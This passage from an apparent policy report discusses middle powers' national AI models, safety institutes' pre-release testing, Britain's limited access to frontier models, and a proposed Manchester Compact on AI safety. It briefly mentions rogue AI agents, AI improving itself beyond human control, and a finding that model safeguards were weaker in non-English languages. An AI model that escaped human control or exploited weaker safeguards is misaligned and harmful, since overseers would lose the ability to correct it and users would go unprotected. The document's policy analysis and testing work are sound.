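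The other part is arithmetic. Suppose that each developer has a 1% chance a year of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and that these chances are independent:

chance of at least one such release = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

With three developers the chance is about 3%, and with ten it is nearly 10%. To bring the chance back to 3%, each of the ten would have to cut its own risk by about 70%. Recent test results are not encouraging, since current national models gave unsafe answers more often on average than leading global models.

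Both parts of the argument assume that the new developers can build something dangerous. Most national models are well behind the frontier, and a criminal could already download a better Chinese model. A Thai or Swiss model therefore adds very little to the risk of misuse, and its developers are not in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The argument applies much better to South Korea's frontier programme, which is meant partly to respond to cyberattacks. A model that can find security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. If the programme succeeds, South Korea will have to decide whether to publish the model's parameters, which it could not take back once they were public.

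Restrictions meant to improve safety can also lead to more AI developers. Stanford FSI reports that foreign reactions to the June 2026 access order focused much more on America's "kill switch" over AI than on the dangerous abilities that worried Washington. Debates about sovereignty in middle powers rarely cover large shared risks such as rogue AI agents or engineered diseases, which seem more remote than economic dependence.

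### What technical capacity adds

One argument for these programmes is that a country with its own experts can test models, spot problems that the developers missed and argue for better rules. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence for this. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and that safety organisations around the world use its testing tools. It has attracted strong researchers despite paying less than private companies. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

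These institutes can do safety work that American laboratories might neglect. In 2025 Singapore led a joint test in which institutes from several countries checked two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. This kind of work requires native speakers and some computing power.

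A safety institute does not need a national model. The British institute tests other developers' systems without building a rival. Public computing power helps, and engineers who have trained a model may be better at finding its weaknesses. But the case for a safety institute is mostly separate from the case for a national developer, which costs far more.

The British institute's main weakness is its limited access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model, so it relies on companies' goodwill. A developer can refuse, or provide the model too late for thorough tests. Domestic developers would be easier to compel, but they do not build the most dangerous models.

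British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* suggests using Britain's safety expertise, researchers and diplomatic ties to make continued British access to AI valuable to both the US government and AI laboratories. Britain's help in testing Fable 5 did not earn it an exemption from the June order, which is a reason for caution about this approach.

Stanford FSI describes a related bargain, in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. Many governments would doubt an American guarantee, and countries with nothing the United States wants would have little to bargain with. Talk of catastrophic risk also persuades few governments whose immediate concern is informal workers losing their jobs to AI.

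### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
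- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science, medicine and the public good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's expertise. The government announced £500 million for cyber defence, protecting public services and testing frontier AI, but did not say how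 much is for testing.

The Compact is only a proposal, with no agreed text or means of enforcement. Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not require. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Waiting avoids putting British companies under rules that their competitors do not face. But a British law could make testing a condition of selling advanced models in the country, which would give the institute the access it lacks and other governments an example to copy.

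The G20 normally decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block the Compact or reduce it to general principles. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on the issue but needs both countries to take part. An earlier Chatham House paper (2026) judged international coordination close to impossible at present, because the two leading countries put national advantage first and middle powers are struggling to catch up. It advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might make agreement possible.

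Middle powers could start cooperating on AI safety without the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. They could share test results, recognise one another's evaluations and report incidents to a common body. They could not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from building a dangerous system, but together they might make independent testing a condition of market access.

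The group would also have to include some countries outside the G20. South Korea, India, Japan and France have their own developers and are G20 members in their own right, but Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE are not members. All of these governments could already apply the Compact's third aim to the developers they support by requiring independent safety tests before release as a condition of public money or subsidised GPUs. They would not need to wait for a treaty or a new law.
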